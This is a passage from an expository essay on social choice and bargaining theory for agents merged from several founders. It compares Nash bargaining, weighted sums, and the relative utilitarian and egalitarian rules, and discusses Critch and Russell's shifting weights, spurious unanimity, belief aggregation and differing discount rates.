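Choosing the lemur ticket over the koala ticket lowers Vera's utility by 0.02 and raises Will's by 0.62, so a weighted sum favours the lemur ticket unless Vera's weight is more than 31 times Will's. But Vera hardly cares whether they buy a ticket, which gives her an advantage in bargaining. The product of their gains over no ticket is 0.025 × 0.24 = 0.006 for the koala ticket and 0.005 × 0.86 = 0.0043 for the lemur ticket, so Nash bargaining between the two tickets selects the koala ticket, which Vera prefers. If they can spin a wheel to choose a ticket, the Nash solution gives the koala ticket a chance of about 57%. This lottery maximises a weighted sum only if Vera's weight is exactly 31 times Will's.

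The commenter then supposed that a new ticket offers a decent chance of an ibis, which Vera badly wants. If the ticket would give Vera a gain of 2 and Will a gain of 0.1, the Nash solution becomes a lottery between the ibis and lemur tickets, and the ratio of Vera's weight to Will's falls from 31 to about 0.38. Vera now has much more to lose if they fail to agree, though neither person's preferences have changed.

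The commenter suggested two ways to keep the weights stable. One is to fix them without looking at the options, for instance in proportion to what each person paid. The other is to find the range of acceptable weights for each decision and choose from the overlap. The second method fails for the shared machine if the founders insist on equal splits, because each day then allows only one ratio of weights and the two ratios differ, so the ranges don't overlap.

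Weights found after the fact can still be useful. Another comment in the thread pointed to research in which a linear formula fitted to an expert's past judgments did better than the expert on new cases, because it captured the expertise with fewer of the mistakes. Founders could negotiate a few decisions themselves, fit weights to the results and leave later decisions to the merged agent. This makes sense if stable weights, plus some errors, explain what they negotiated. It would misrepresent founders who always divide the day equally, because an agent that puts a weight of 1.5 on B, as a compromise between the weights for the two days, never divides a day.

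### One preference for each set

*Rational Bargaining* (Peitler, 2024) takes a position between fixed weights and Nash bargaining. It calls a rule rational if, for each set of options, some expected-utility maximiser would most prefer the option the rule chooses. The maximiser can differ from set to set.

The Nash solution fails even this test. When two people want one indivisible item, as in Diamond's example, it selects a fair coin toss and rejects both direct allocations, which no expected-utility maximiser would do. Peitler accepts a coin toss to break a tie that the main principle has already produced. Equal weights with a tie-breaking rule can therefore reproduce the Nash solution for this item or for a quiet day, but no tie-breaking rule lets the same weights reproduce it on a busy day.

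Peitler instead defends the relative utilitarian solution. It rescales each agent's utility so that disagreement is worth 0 and the agent's best feasible outcome is worth 1, and then maximises the sum. On a quiet day this gives A and B equal weights. On a busy day A's best outcome is worth 2, so the rule halves A's utilities, and the weights become 1 for A and 2 for B. *Putting Context into Preference Aggregation* (2026) arrives at the same kind of rule under the name "menu-contingent utilitarianism", where the menu contains the alternatives that no agent finds worse than disagreement.

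The three rules differ in two respects:

| Rule | Ranks utility points the same way in every set | Ranks lotteries by expected utility within each set |
|---|---|---|
| Nash solution | yes | no |
| Relative utilitarian solution | no | yes |
| Weighted sum with fixed weights | yes | yes |

Pareto optimality within each set does not decide between them.

### Choosing a policy instead of an outcome

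Nisan, who wrote *A fungibility theorem*, agreed that a rule can be Pareto-optimal in every set without maximising a fixed weighted sum. But if the founders have a prior over the sets the merged agent might face, each rule has an expected utility for each founder, and they can compare rules in the same way as single outcomes. Nisan told kilobug that if the founders can bind themselves, and if we ignore computational difficulty, "there is only one situation", in which they choose a policy that specifies what to do in every set and never have to make another decision.

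Since the founders can also draw a policy at random, the separating-line theorem applies, and a Pareto-optimal policy maximises some weighted sum. If the sets have probabilities p1, p2, …, the policy's total score is

p1 × (score of its choice in set 1) + p2 × (score of its choice in set 2) + …

The policy's choice in one set does not limit its choice in another. The total is therefore at its maximum only if the policy maximises the weighted sum in every set with positive probability. So the same weights apply to all the sets, as the second claim requires.

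In the shared machine example, suppose quiet and busy days are equally likely. Splitting the machine equally every day gives A an average utility of (0.5 + 1)/2 = 0.75 and B an average of 0.5. If B instead gets the whole machine on quiet days and A gets it on busy days, the utilities are (0, 1) and (2, 0), and the averages are (1, 0.5), which is better for A and no worse for B. If B also gets an eighth of each busy day, the averages are (0.875, 0.5625), and both do better than with equal splits. An equal split is Pareto-optimal on each day, but always splitting equally is not a Pareto-optimal policy, because it does not concentrate A's time on busy days, when A benefits most from the machine.

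In Mongin and Pivato's (2018) terms, Nisan applies the Pareto principle ex ante, before the founders know what kind of day it is. The Nash solution, applied separately to each day, satisfies the principle only ex post, once they know.

The founders can still use Nash bargaining if they bargain once, over policies. The policy worth (1, 0.5) has a product of 0.5, the highest of any policy, while the policy of equal splits has a product of 0.375. Once they agree on the first policy, the founders can build an agent that gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of 1.5.

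Nisan's argument assumes that nobody cares how the merged agent reaches its decisions. In a reply, Nisan proposed treating the agent and its coin as outside the world, so that the agent cannot have preferences about its own decision procedure. cousin_it described a related approach in which agents have no probabilities, only utility functions over "combined outcomes" that specify what happens in every possible world. Any Pareto-optimal way to merge agents with utility functions U and V must then behave like an agent that maximises aU + bV. cousin_it added that the theory doesn't help in choosing a and b.

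### Weights that depend on the prior

Wei Dai replied that different priors lead to different weights. Suppose A and B use Nash bargaining to choose a policy, and let q be the probability of a quiet day.

| Probability of a quiet day | Expected utilities of A and B | Weights that allow the policy |
|---|---|---|
| below 1/2 | (1, 1/2) | 1 and 2 |
| from 1/2 to 2/3 | (2 − 2q, q) | 1 and anything from 1 to 2 |
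| above 2/3 | (1 − q/2, 1 − q/2) | 1 and 1 |

With q = 0.3, for example, B gets the quiet days and two-sevenths of each busy day. With q = 0.8, A gets the busy days and a quarter of each quiet day. No single set of weights fits both policies, because the first requires a weight of 2 on B and the second a weight of 1. The two claims therefore differ at this higher level too. Each prior has suitable weights, but the procedure that turns priors into policies does not maximise one weighted sum.

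Nisan suggested that someone uncertain about which prior to use could form a prior over priors and choose a policy on that basis. This makes the weights fixed again, but only relative to the new prior. In an addendum to the post, Nisan acknowledged that the weighted sums that improve on someone's current policy depend heavily on that person's beliefs, and that it is unclear whether to use past or present ones. (The next section discusses weights that shift with evidence.)

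Wei Dai's other objection is that if the right weights depend on the shape of the Pareto frontier, the founders must compute the frontier first, which already involves optimising for each founder separately. In the example, we found the correct weight on B by working out the best policy and checking which weights allowed it. Nisan conceded that the theorem does not help with this computation. The two also concluded that they had partly misunderstood each other, since an agent's policy can maximise some function even if the agent's algorithm does not compute expected values.

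This resolves most of the dispute. Nisan is right about how a Pareto-optimal merged agent behaves, given a prior and a binding choice of policy, but Wei Dai is right that this doesn't tell the founders how to design the agent. They could program it to maximise a weighted sum, to follow a written plan, or to evaluate whole policies by the product of expected utilities, and it might behave the same way in each case.

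The weighted sum has a practical advantage when the founders have an independent way to estimate the weights. If between half and two-thirds of days are quiet, any weight on B strictly between 1 and 2 singles out the policy in the table, so a rough estimate is enough. At other odds, the policy divides one kind of day between the agents, so the correct weights leave a tie and the founders must also specify how to break it.

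### Myerson's theorems on timing

Nisan's argument applies to one prior at a time. Myerson (1981), in *Utilitarianism, Egalitarianism, and the Timing Effect in Social Choice Problems*, instead asked what follows if a rule treats decisions consistently whether they are made before or after uncertainty resolves. He considered rules that select a point from every convex set of feasible utilities, where each set also contains any point the agents could reach by throwing utility away.

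Suppose the founders will face set S with probability p and set T otherwise. If they choose a policy in advance, their feasible expected utilities form the set

pS + (1 − p)T,

which contains every point p × s + (1 − p) × t, with s from S and t from T. Let f(S) be the point that the rule selects from S. The rule is *linear* if

f(pS + (1 − p)T) = p × f(S) + (1 − p) × f(T).

The left side is what the founders expect if they apply the rule now, to the choice of a policy. The right side is what they expect if they wait and apply it to whichever set they then face. Under a linear rule, the timing makes no difference to anyone. Peitler calls a condition of this kind dynamic consistency. The rule is *concave* if the left side is at least as high as the right for every agent, so nobody expects to gain by waiting.

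Myerson proved two theorems:

- A rule that is Pareto-optimal and linear is utilitarian, meaning here that it maximises a weighted sum with the same weights in every set.
- A rule that is Pareto-optimal, concave and independent of irrelevant alternatives is either utilitarian or egalitarian.

One of Nash's conditions, independence of irrelevant alternatives, requires a rule to keep selecting the same point when other points are removed from the set. An egalitarian rule raises all the agents' utilities together in fixed proportions until they can rise no further. For simplicity, we can use the version that gives every agent the same utility.

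The first theorem follows from results we already have:

1. Take any finite list of sets and give each the same probability. By linearity, the rule's choice from the combined set is the average of its choices from the sets on the list.
2. That average is Pareto-optimal in the combined set, so it maximises some weighted sum there.
3. As in Nisan's argument, the rule's choice from each set on the list must maximise the same weighted sum.
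4. So the sets on any finite list share some weights. Weights that add up to 1 form a compact set, and the weights that suit any one feasible set form a closed part of it. If any finitely many such parts overlap, they all have a point in common, which gives weights that work for every feasible set.

Bachi and Rachmilevitch (2022) state this theorem with the weaker Pareto standard, which excludes a point only if some alternative is better for everyone. They also show that a rule for two people is linear and meets that standard exactly when it is utilitarian with what they call an "egalitarian tie-breaking". A utilitarian rule that breaks ties differently can therefore fail to be linear.

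The shared machine example shows how timing affects different rules. The table gives the expected utilities of A and B when quiet and busy days are equally likely.

| Rule | Applied after the kind of day is known | Applied in advance to policies |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum with weights 1 and 1.5 | (1, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) |
| Nash solution | (0.75, 0.5) | (1, 0.5) |
| Equal utilities | (0.583, 0.583) | (0.667, 0.667) |

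Only the weighted sum gives the same result whether the agents decide early or wait. Under the equal-utilities rule, both agents gain by deciding early, as concavity requires. The Nash solution also satisfies concavity here, but in other cases the agents can disagree about when to bargain. Suppose a fair coin toss determines whether A and B get to divide a quiet day or receive a fixed outcome worth (1, 0.2). If they wait, the Nash solution gives them (0.5, 0.5) when they get the quiet day, so their expected utilities are (0.75, 0.35). If they bargain in advance, they agree that B will get 90% of any quiet day, and their expected utilities are (0.55, 0.55), so A prefers to wait and B prefers to bargain in advance.

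Perles and Maschler study this kind of conflict in *The super-additive solution for the Nash bargaining game*. They note that a feasible set often represents expectations about uncertain events, so it changes as those events unfold, and agents may want to delay agreement. Their solution always makes immediate agreement preferable to waiting for a new feasible set. It is neither utilitarian nor egalitarian, and Myerson's second theorem does not apply to it because it violates independence of irrelevant alternatives.

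Linearity supports Nisan's side of the dispute and answers Wei Dai's rejoinder. Under a linear rule, the choice in each set doesn't depend on how likely the other sets are, so one list of weights fits every prior. Concavity helps Nisan less. It gives all the founders a reason to choose a policy early, but it allows the egalitarian rule, which has no fixed weights. That rule selects (1/2, 1/2) on a quiet day and (2/3, 2/3) on a busy one, and these points need different weights, as the Nash solutions do. Independence of irrelevant alternatives doesn't favour either side by itself, because both the Nash solution and a fixed weighted sum with consistent tie-breaking satisfy it.

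The founders may have a good reason to reject linearity. If they think utility numbers have no meaning beyond each agent's own preferences, they will want a rule whose outcome doesn't depend on the choice of units, which rules out a weighted sum with fixed weights. In *Timing effect in bargaining and ex ante efficiency* (2018), Baris keeps Nash's other conditions, including independence from units, but replaces independence of irrelevant alternatives with a weak form of linearity, which yields the relative utilitarian solution. This solution uses the same weights in two feasible sets if each agent's best utility is the same in both. A's best utility differs between quiet and busy days, so the weights differ too.

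Peitler also characterises the ordinary utilitarian sum, by dropping the requirement to ignore units and imposing independence of irrelevant alternatives in full. Peitler recommends the sum when the numbers have an absolute meaning, for example when they measure how much each person would pay for an outcome. The founders' disagreement about fixed weights may therefore depend on whether they accept a common unit that stays the same from one decision to the next.

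### Commitment to fixed weights

Founders who agree on a policy in advance may still want to abandon it later. Under the policy worth (1, 0.5), A gets nothing on a quiet day, when an equal split would give it 0.5. On a busy day, B would likewise do better with an equal split. If the losing founder can always force a new round of Nash bargaining, they return to equal splits and expected utilities of (0.75, 0.5).

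A merged agent with weights of 1 and 1.5 has no reason to reopen the agreement. It scores B's exclusive use at 1.5 and an equal split at 1.25 on a quiet day, and A's exclusive use at 2 and an equal split at 1.75 on a busy day. The founders still have to give up the power to take the machine back or change the weights. An egalitarian agent that reapplied its rule each morning would depart from its own best policy, so the founders would also have to make it follow the original plan.

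A and B can get part of the gain from a partial commitment. If each insists on a utility of at least 0.2 every day, they can choose (0.2, 0.8) on quiet days and (1.6, 0.2) on busy days, for average utilities of (0.9, 0.5).

Peitler quotes the American Arbitration Association's statement that its arbitrators decide clearly for one party in over 94.5% of cases. This shows that people accept procedures that rarely end in compromise. It doesn't show that arbitrators maximise a weighted sum, since one party may have the better legal case.

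B may still have reasons to refuse the policy worth (1, 0.5). That policy gives A the entire gain over equal splits, and if B accepts every change that leaves it no worse off, A has no need to offer more. By holding out, B might get the policy worth (0.875, 0.5625) instead. abramdemski suggested more generally that bargaining with agents who have different ideas of fairness may show why an agent should not take every Pareto improvement.

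B may also doubt the forecast. Equal splits give B 0.5 whatever the proportion of quiet days. If B gets only the quiet days and these are only one day in ten, B's average falls to 0.1, while A's is 1.8. Giving B all the quiet days and A all the busy ones beats equal splits for both agents only if the proportion of quiet days is between a half and two-thirds. For other proportions, other policies beat equal splits, but the founders need to know the odds to find them.

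## Agents who differ in beliefs or in time preference

So far all the agents have agreed on every probability. Now suppose Alice and Bob own a merged agent that will award an indivisible prize, worth 1 to whoever gets it and 0 to the other. The merged agent first sees a signal that is either red or green. Alice thinks red has a 90% chance, and Bob thinks green does. Neither cares about the signal for its own sake.

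If the merged agent gives Alice the prize on red and Bob the prize on green, each founder expects 0.9, compared with 0.5 from a fair coin toss. But fixed weights and a single pooled belief about the signal do not lead to this policy. The merged agent has already seen the signal when it chooses, so its choice depends only on the weights. If the weights differ, the same founder wins on either signal. If they are equal, giving the prize to either founder scores the same, and the merged agent could just as easily give Bob the prize on red and Alice the prize on green, which each founder expects to be worth 0.1.

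Fixed weights sometimes rule out the policy the founders want. In an example from *Servant of Many Masters* (Critch and Russell, 2017), a robot can give a cake to Alice, give it to Bob or split it. Each values a whole cake at 30 and half a cake at 20. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will be red, and Bob is 90% sure that it will be green. If the robot gives a red cake to Alice and a green one to Bob, each expects 27.

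| Alice's share of the total weight | What the robot does with a cake of either colour |
|---|---|
| below 1/3 | gives it to Bob |
| between 1/3 and 2/3 | splits it |
| above 2/3 | gives it to Alice |

At a weight of exactly 1/3 or 2/3, two of these actions tie, but the founder with the smaller weight still gets at most half the cake. So under any fixed weights, at least one founder expects 20 or less.

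### How the weights shift

We can calculate each founder's expected utility from a policy using that founder's own probabilities. As long as the founders can also draw a policy at random with odds they agree on, the separating-line argument still applies, and a Pareto-optimal policy maximises

w_A × E_A[u_A] + w_B × E_B[u_B]

for some nonnegative weights, where E_A is an expectation under Alice's beliefs and E_B one under Bob's. If the merged agent sees one signal s before acting, this sum has a separate part for each signal:

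w_A × P_A(s) × E_A[u_A given s] + w_B × P_B(s) × E_B[u_B given s].

The merged agent's action on red doesn't affect the part for green, so it must maximise each part separately. After seeing s, it acts as if the weights were w_A × P_A(s) and w_B × P_B(s). If the founders start with equal weights, a red signal changes the weights to 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45 for Alice and 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 for Bob, or 0.9 and 0.1 after we divide by their total. Alice therefore gets the prize. In the other example, she gets the whole cake because 0.9 is above 2/3.

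After more observations, each founder's weight is its initial weight times the probability that founder gave to everything the merged agent has seen, given the merged agent's actions. If a second signal with the same odds is also red, the ratio of the weights rises from 9:1 to 81:1.

Critch and Russell's main theorem is that a Pareto-optimal agent judges each principal's utility by that principal's beliefs and shifts weight towards the principals whose beliefs better predict its observations. Harsanyi's fixed weights are the special case in which the principals share the same beliefs, because their weights then all change by the same factor. Critch and Russell state the theorem as an equivalence, but if a weight can be zero, the equivalence holds only for the weaker Pareto standard, as the unit square showed. Their 2018 version with Nishant Desai, *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto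 Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*, uses that standard.

The calculation has the same form as using Bayes' rule to update probabilities on evidence. The merged agent behaves as if it were unsure whether the correct pair is Alice's beliefs and utility function or Bob's. Critch (2017), in *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning*, calls this hypothesis a fiction, since the colour of a cake is not evidence of whose preferences matter. But he suggests that a person who approximately follows such a rule might experience the shift as finding the answer to a moral question.

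### An experiment on a frozen lake

Desai, Critch and Russell built a simple agent of this kind and ran it in FrozenLake, a grid world where an agent walks to a goal. They gave the grid two goals, one for each principal. Principal 1 believes that every move succeeds. Principal 2 believes that each move has a 0.2 probability of taking the agent to the wrong neighbouring square. The researchers computed the agent's policy with a standard planning method that used 331 sample belief states.

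In the first run, every move succeeded. The agent set off towards goal 2, but by frame 9 it had made eight successful moves, and it turned towards goal 1. Principal 2 had given those eight successes a probability of 0.8^8, or about 0.17, so principal 1's weight had grown about sixfold relative to principal 2's. In the second run, moves could fail, and the first one did. Principal 1 had considered this impossible, so its weight fell to zero and the agent went to goal 2.

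The researchers also estimated the losing principal's expected reward at each point by simulating 100 continuations in the world that principal believed in. In the first run, principal 2 expected a good chance of success until frame 9, after which its expected reward fell sharply. In the second, principal 1 saw no chance of success after a single move. Either principal might then want to end the cooperation, so the founders need to commit to the policy in advance.

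The two runs illustrate the theorem in a very simple world, where the agent follows the rule by design. They also show that a founder who rules out an event loses all its weight if that event happens. If principal 1 had given a failed move even a 1% chance, the first failure would have divided its relative weight by 20 instead of reducing it to zero.

### Spurious unanimity

The bet on the cake looks much worse to someone who doesn't share the founders' beliefs. It gives one of them 30 and the other nothing, when splitting the cake would give them 20 each. If red has probability r, the bet is worth 30r to Alice and 30 × (1 − r) to Bob, so it is better than half a cake for Alice only if r is above 2/3, and for Bob only if r is below 1/3. For any r, at least one of them would do better with half a cake, and both would if r is between 1/3 and 2/3. They agree to the bet only because at least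 one of them is mistaken about the odds.

In *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, Mongin (2015) argues that such agreements carry no normative weight. In his example, the people of a poor country all want a bridge to a richer neighbour. Some want their traditional way of life to end and expect the bridge to end it. The others value that way of life and expect the bridge to bring only a little extra convenience. An international organisation is willing to pay for the bridge, but Mongin thinks it shouldn't treat the people's unanimity as a reason to pay.

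Mongin's argument does not assume that anyone is irrational. He holds that an outside observer needs reasons for preferring one option, and that a bare preference is not a reason. The observer therefore has to look at the reasons behind people's preferences, and in this case those reasons conflict. So the unanimity gives the observer no reason to build the bridge or to oppose it.

Even a small disagreement about probabilities can produce spurious unanimity. Suppose Alice thinks the chance of rain is 30% and Bob thinks it is 20%. They can bet on the event "it rains, or it stays dry and a fair die shows 1 or 2". Alice puts the probability of this event at 0.3 + 0.7/3, or about 53%, and Bob puts it at about 47%. If Alice gets a prize when the event happens and Bob gets it otherwise, each expects a slightly better chance of winning than a fair coin toss would give. Mongin shows that in Leonard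 Savage's standard theory of choice under uncertainty, two people can always find such bets if their probabilities differ and they disagree about which of two outcomes is better.

The objection is strongest when the merged agent acts like a public official responsible for how people's lives turn out. It is weaker when the founders are signing a contract, because each has a reason to accept the bet given their own beliefs. But a founder who learns that the other is equally well informed and disagrees may have a reason to doubt their own probability estimates.

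### Combining beliefs and utilities separately

To avoid such bets, the founders could combine their beliefs into one set of probabilities and their utilities into one utility function, and have the merged agent maximise expected utility. Hylland and Zeckhauser (1979), in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation*, proved that this conflicts with Pareto optimality. They assumed that the group's beliefs depend only on the members' beliefs and its values only on the members' values, that the group adopts any belief its members all share, and that its decisions are always Pareto-optimal. Only dictatorial rules for combining beliefs meet these conditions.

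Mongin proved a related theorem in 1995, using Savage's framework, which derives both probabilities and utilities from an agent's preferences. As Mongin and Pivato explain it, suppose two people have different utility functions, and they and the merged agent all satisfy Savage's axioms. If the merged agent also respects their unanimous preferences, the two people must have the same probabilities. (The theorem needs sufficiently varied outcomes.)

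We can see the conflict in the prize example if we add a third outcome in which nobody gets the prize, worth 0 to everyone. Let q be the merged agent's probability of red, and let v(Alice) and v(Bob) be its utilities when Alice or Bob gets the prize. As in Harsanyi's theorem, respect for unanimous preferences means that its expected utility must be a weighted sum of the founders' expected utilities, here with positive weights. The contributions of each outcome must therefore match:

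| Who gets the prize | On red | On green |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | q × v(Alice) = 0.9 × w_A | (1 − q) × v(Alice) = 0.1 × w_A |
| Bob | q × v(Bob) = 0.1 × w_B | (1 − q) × v(Bob) = 0.9 × w_B |

Dividing the two entries in the first row gives q = 9(1 − q). The second row gives 1 − q = 9q, and no probability q satisfies both equations.

An agent with shifting weights avoids the contradiction because the value it puts on Alice's having the prize depends on the signal. Savage's axioms rule this out, since they require an agent to value outcomes the same way in every state of the world. Mongin and Pivato consider dropping that requirement, but point out that the merged agent's probabilities are then not unique. For example, we could say that it gives red a probability of 50% and cares nine times as much about Alice on red as on green, or that it gives red 90% and cares about Alice equally in both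 cases. (Its concern for Bob would have to change to match.) This matters if the merged agent is supposed to have beliefs of its own, but founders who only want it to act on their agreement can accept the ambiguity.

Relaxing Savage's best-known axiom, the sure-thing principle, does not alone remove the impossibility. Mongin and Pivato report that it remains even if we require only that an agent prefer an option that is better in every state.

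### Narrower Pareto conditions

Other researchers keep a single set of beliefs for the group and weaken the Pareto condition instead. In 2004, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler proposed applying it only to choices whose results depend on events that everyone gives the same probability. The group's utility function is then a weighted sum of the members' utility functions, and its probabilities are a weighted average of theirs. With equal weights, the robot gives red a probability of 50% and splits the cake. Rejecting the bet doesn't violate the new condition, because Alice and Bob disagree about the probability of red.

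The condition can still mislead a group whose members have private information. In an example from Mongin and Pivato, A and B initially give three states probabilities of 49%, 2% and 49%. A then learns that the third state is false, and B learns that the first is false. Together they have enough information to conclude that the second state is true, but each separately gives it a probability of only about 4%, so the average is also about 4%. Suppose one option pays both of them 100 in the first and third states, and another pays both of them 100 in the second. Each thinks that the first option has a 96% chance of paying, so the narrower condition applies and requires the group to choose that option, even though it pays nothing in the second state, which is the true one.

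A and B could solve this problem by talking if they started with the same probabilities. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two people start with the same probabilities and their revised probabilities are common knowledge (each knows them, knows that the other knows them, and so on), then those revised probabilities must be equal. Critch and Russell assume that the principals know one another's beliefs and have finished revising their own. So if the principals still disagree under these assumptions, they must have started with different probabilities.

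Real founders may not reach a Pareto-optimal agreement. Critch notes that Alice might want to trade some of her weight for Bob's information, and that the theorem includes no procedure for such a trade. Founders might also misreport their beliefs to gain influence. For example, if Bob has private evidence that the signal will be green and knows that Alice will bet on red at even odds, he has a reason to hide his evidence, because she might decline the bet if she knew about it.

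Another problem with averaging probabilities is that the result depends on whether the agents average before or after learning something new. Suppose A gives red, green and blue probabilities of 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and B gives them 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. On average, they give red 0.45 and green 0.1. If they then learn that the colour isn't blue, revising the average raises red to about 0.82. But if A and B each revise their own probabilities first, they give red about 0.89 and 0.5, which average to about 0.69.

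Geometric averages avoid this. In the example, they make red √8 (about 2.8) times as likely as green in either order. Dietrich (2021), in *Fully Bayesian Aggregation*, shows that a group must combine utilities by a weighted sum and beliefs by a weighted geometric average if it is to maximise expected utility and revise its beliefs by Bayes' rule, provided its aggregation rule also meets a minimal Pareto condition and a continuity condition.

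Some results also address the choice of units. *Belief-Averaged Relative Utilitarianism* (2020) gives axioms for a rule that averages everyone's beliefs and adds up their utilities after rescaling them to the same range. Other results allow agents who cannot settle on a single probability for each event. Kurata and Nakamura (2026), in *Agreement with reservation of judgment under risk*, describe one where each member of a group has a set of probabilities. Under a weakened Pareto condition, each probability in the group's set must be a weighted average of probabilities from the members' sets.

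Pivato and Tchouante (2022), in *Bayesian social aggregation with almost-objective uncertainty*, think that a theorem about how to weigh people's interests shouldn't also determine what the group believes. They narrow the Pareto condition further, to events whose probabilities people agree on almost regardless of their other beliefs. For example, Alice may expect a warm day tomorrow and Bob a cold one, but both will give a probability of about one half that the sixth decimal digit of the temperature is even. Pivato and Tchouante consider sequences of such events whose probabilities people come ever closer to agreeing on, and apply the Pareto condition only to preferences in the limit.

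Their condition holds exactly when the group's utility function is a weighted sum of the members' utility functions. It also covers several kinds of agent that do not maximise expected utility. It places no restriction on the group's beliefs, so the founders can give the merged agent whatever beliefs the evidence best supports, which is attractive if the merged agent will know more than they do. Pitis (2023), in *Consistent Aggregation of Objectives with Diverse Time Preferences Requires Non-Markovian Rewards*, criticises the 2018 version of shifting weights when the merged agent is better informed, because it would settle bets that it knows to be bad for one of its principals. Pitis suggests trying to reconcile the principals' probabilities instead.

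The drawback is that the founders have to give up bets they both want. Before they see the cake, Alice and Bob each expect to lose 7 units if the robot always splits it.

### Different discount rates

Agents can also differ in how much they care about the future. An agent with a daily discount factor of 0.9 values a reward t days from now at 0.9^t times the same reward today. Suppose A has a factor of 0.9 and B has a factor of 0.5. They share a machine forever, and each day's use is worth 1 to whoever gets it, before discounting. Splitting every day equally is worth 5 to A and 1 to B. If B instead gets the first two days and A gets all the rest, the machine is worth 8.1 to A and 1.5 to B.

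Both founders gain, as they expected to with the bet on the cake, but here neither needs to be mistaken about anything. B cares more about the first two days. The objection from spurious unanimity therefore does not apply here, unless there is a correct discount rate that everyone ought to use. Pitis leaves open whether there is one.

The mathematics is the same as before, with discount factors in place of probabilities. A Pareto-optimal plan maximises a weighted sum of the founders' discounted rewards, so at step t the merged agent uses the weights

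w_A × 0.9^t and w_B × 0.5^t.

If the founders start with equal weights, their weights after five steps are about 0.59 and 0.031, a ratio of 19 to 1. After 20 steps the ratio is about 127,000 to 1. The more patient founder always gains weight relative to the other, whereas founders who differ in beliefs don't know in advance who will gain. The plan that gives B the first two days corresponds to starting weights of 1 for A and 2 for B.

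An agent that ignores the shift can end up with the worst plan available. Pitis illustrates this with a person who can work or play each day. Play is worth 0.5 a day, with a discount factor of 0.5, and work is worth 0.3 a day, with a factor of 0.9. The values of four plans, with equal weights on the two goals, are as follows:

| Plan | Value |
|---|---|
| always play | 1.00 |
| always work | 3.00 |
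| play once, then always work | 3.20 |
| play twice, then always work | 3.18 |

The best plan is to play today and work from tomorrow. But if the person goes back to equal weights each day, the same plan always looks best, so they never start work. If the weights shift instead, play is worth 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 on the second day and work is worth 0.9 × 0.3 = 0.27, so the person starts work as planned.

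Pitis proves that a merged agent with fixed weights cannot avoid this problem in general. Suppose the merged agent satisfies the expected-utility axioms and Pareto indifference, so that it values plans by a weighted sum of A's and B's utilities, with weights w_A and w_B. Today, it weights their utilities from tomorrow on by w_A × 0.9 and w_B × 0.5. To rank tomorrow's options the same way on both days, it needs these weights to be in the same ratio as w_A and w_B. That is possible only if the discount factors are equal or one of the weights is zero.

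The merged agent's reward must therefore depend on history. In reinforcement learning, a reward is usually Markovian, meaning it depends only on the current state and action. But in the example, play must count for 0.5 on the first day and 0.25 on the second, although the person's situation and action are the same. When discount factors are constant, the merged agent only has to keep track of how many steps have passed. Pitis also allows factors that vary with the state and action, which makes the weights depend on the path the agent has taken. The agent then only has to remember one extra number per founder, which is the product of that founder's discount factors so far, relative to the merged agent's own.

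Consistency lets the first day's preferences control the entire future. This is troubling if later days belong to later generations or if people's preferences change. Pitis proposes a compromise called historical discounting. At each step, the agent updates its weights as before, multiplies the result by a number η between 0 and 1, and adds 1 − η times the weights that current preferences would give. In a test of this rule, the person's preferences shift from ordinary play towards occasional play over the first ten steps.

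| η | Best plan | Value by the first day's preferences |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | play for 5 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.635 |
| 0.5 | play for 3 steps, then every 10 steps | 2.932 |
| 0.9 | play once, work for 14 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.105 |
| 0.98 | play once, work for 50 steps, then play every 10 steps | 3.198 |
| 1 | play once, then always work | 3.200 |

With η at 0.98, the first day's preferences lose less than 0.1% of the best possible value, and the later preferences still eventually dominate. Lower values are riskier for founders who have traded early benefits for later ones. In the shared machine example, if the merged agent's own discount factor is 1, setting η to 0.98 still gives B the first two days and A the rest. With η at 0.5, B's weight stays above A's, so B keeps the machine forever.

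## What the theory leaves undetermined

Every rule for merging agents contains numbers that Pareto optimality doesn't supply. For a merged agent that maximises aU + bV, cousin_it remarked in a comment on abramdemski's post, the theory "sheds no light on choosing a and b". The founders have to settle such numbers themselves, and how many there are depends on the rule. (In this section, the agents again share the same probabilities and discount rates. If they differ, the weights below are the starting weights.)

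### How many numbers each rule needs

With n agents, a weighted sum has n weights. Multiplying all of them by the same positive number changes no decision, so only n − 1 ratios matter. Ten founders, for example, have to choose nine ratios.

Setting the ratios between the agents' weights leaves the founders fewer numbers to choose when the merged agent faces many decisions, because the same n − 1 ratios apply to all of them. For a single decision, they could specify a point on the Pareto frontier directly with no more numbers than that, since the frontier has at most n − 1 dimensions.

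A ranked list also needs an order and weights for the later rounds. All the survivors of round 1 have the same first score, so adding a multiple of the first round's weights to the second round's does not change the result. Round 2 therefore adds only n − 2 numbers, round 3 adds n − 3, and so on, for a total of at most n(n − 1)/2 across all rounds. With two agents, round 2 adds no numbers, because the tied points lie on a segment and the founders only have to say which agent the tie-break favours.

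If the founders draw at random among m lists, they must choose the lists and m − 1 probabilities. The probabilities alone can determine the distribution. For example, when A and B divide one unit of a good and their utilities equal their shares, every division ties under equal weights. The founders can give A any expected share by drawing between a list that breaks ties in favour of A and one that favours B, since A's expected share equals the probability of the first list.

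A weighted geometric mean needs n − 1 ratios of exponents and a zero point for each agent, or 2n − 1 numbers. In a single decision, changing the exponents can have the same effect as changing the zero points. If the exponents are equal but A's zero is at 0.2, the merged agent divides one unit of the good by maximising (x − 0.2) × (1 − x), which gives A a share x of 0.6. Exponents of 0.6 and 0.4 with both zeros at 0 give the same division. But if there are two units to divide, the first merged agent gives A 1.1 units and the second gives A 1.2.

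With two agents, the max-min rule raises both utilities along a straight line until the line leaves the feasible set, so the founders must choose the line's slope and position.

| Rule | What n founders must choose | What two founders must choose |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | n − 1 ratios of weights | one ratio |
| Ranked list | the order, and up to n(n − 1)/2 ratios | one ratio, and whom ties favour |
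| Random draw among m lists | the lists, and m − 1 probabilities | the same |
| Weighted geometric mean | n − 1 ratios of exponents, and n zeros | one ratio and two zeros |
| Max-min | n − 1 ratios of gains, and n − 1 numbers for the line's position | a slope and a position |

### Weights and units

A weight has no meaning apart from the unit of the utility function it multiplies. If we double all of A's utilities and halve A's weight, A's term in the sum stays the same:

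(w_A / 2) × (2 × u_A) = w_A × u_A.

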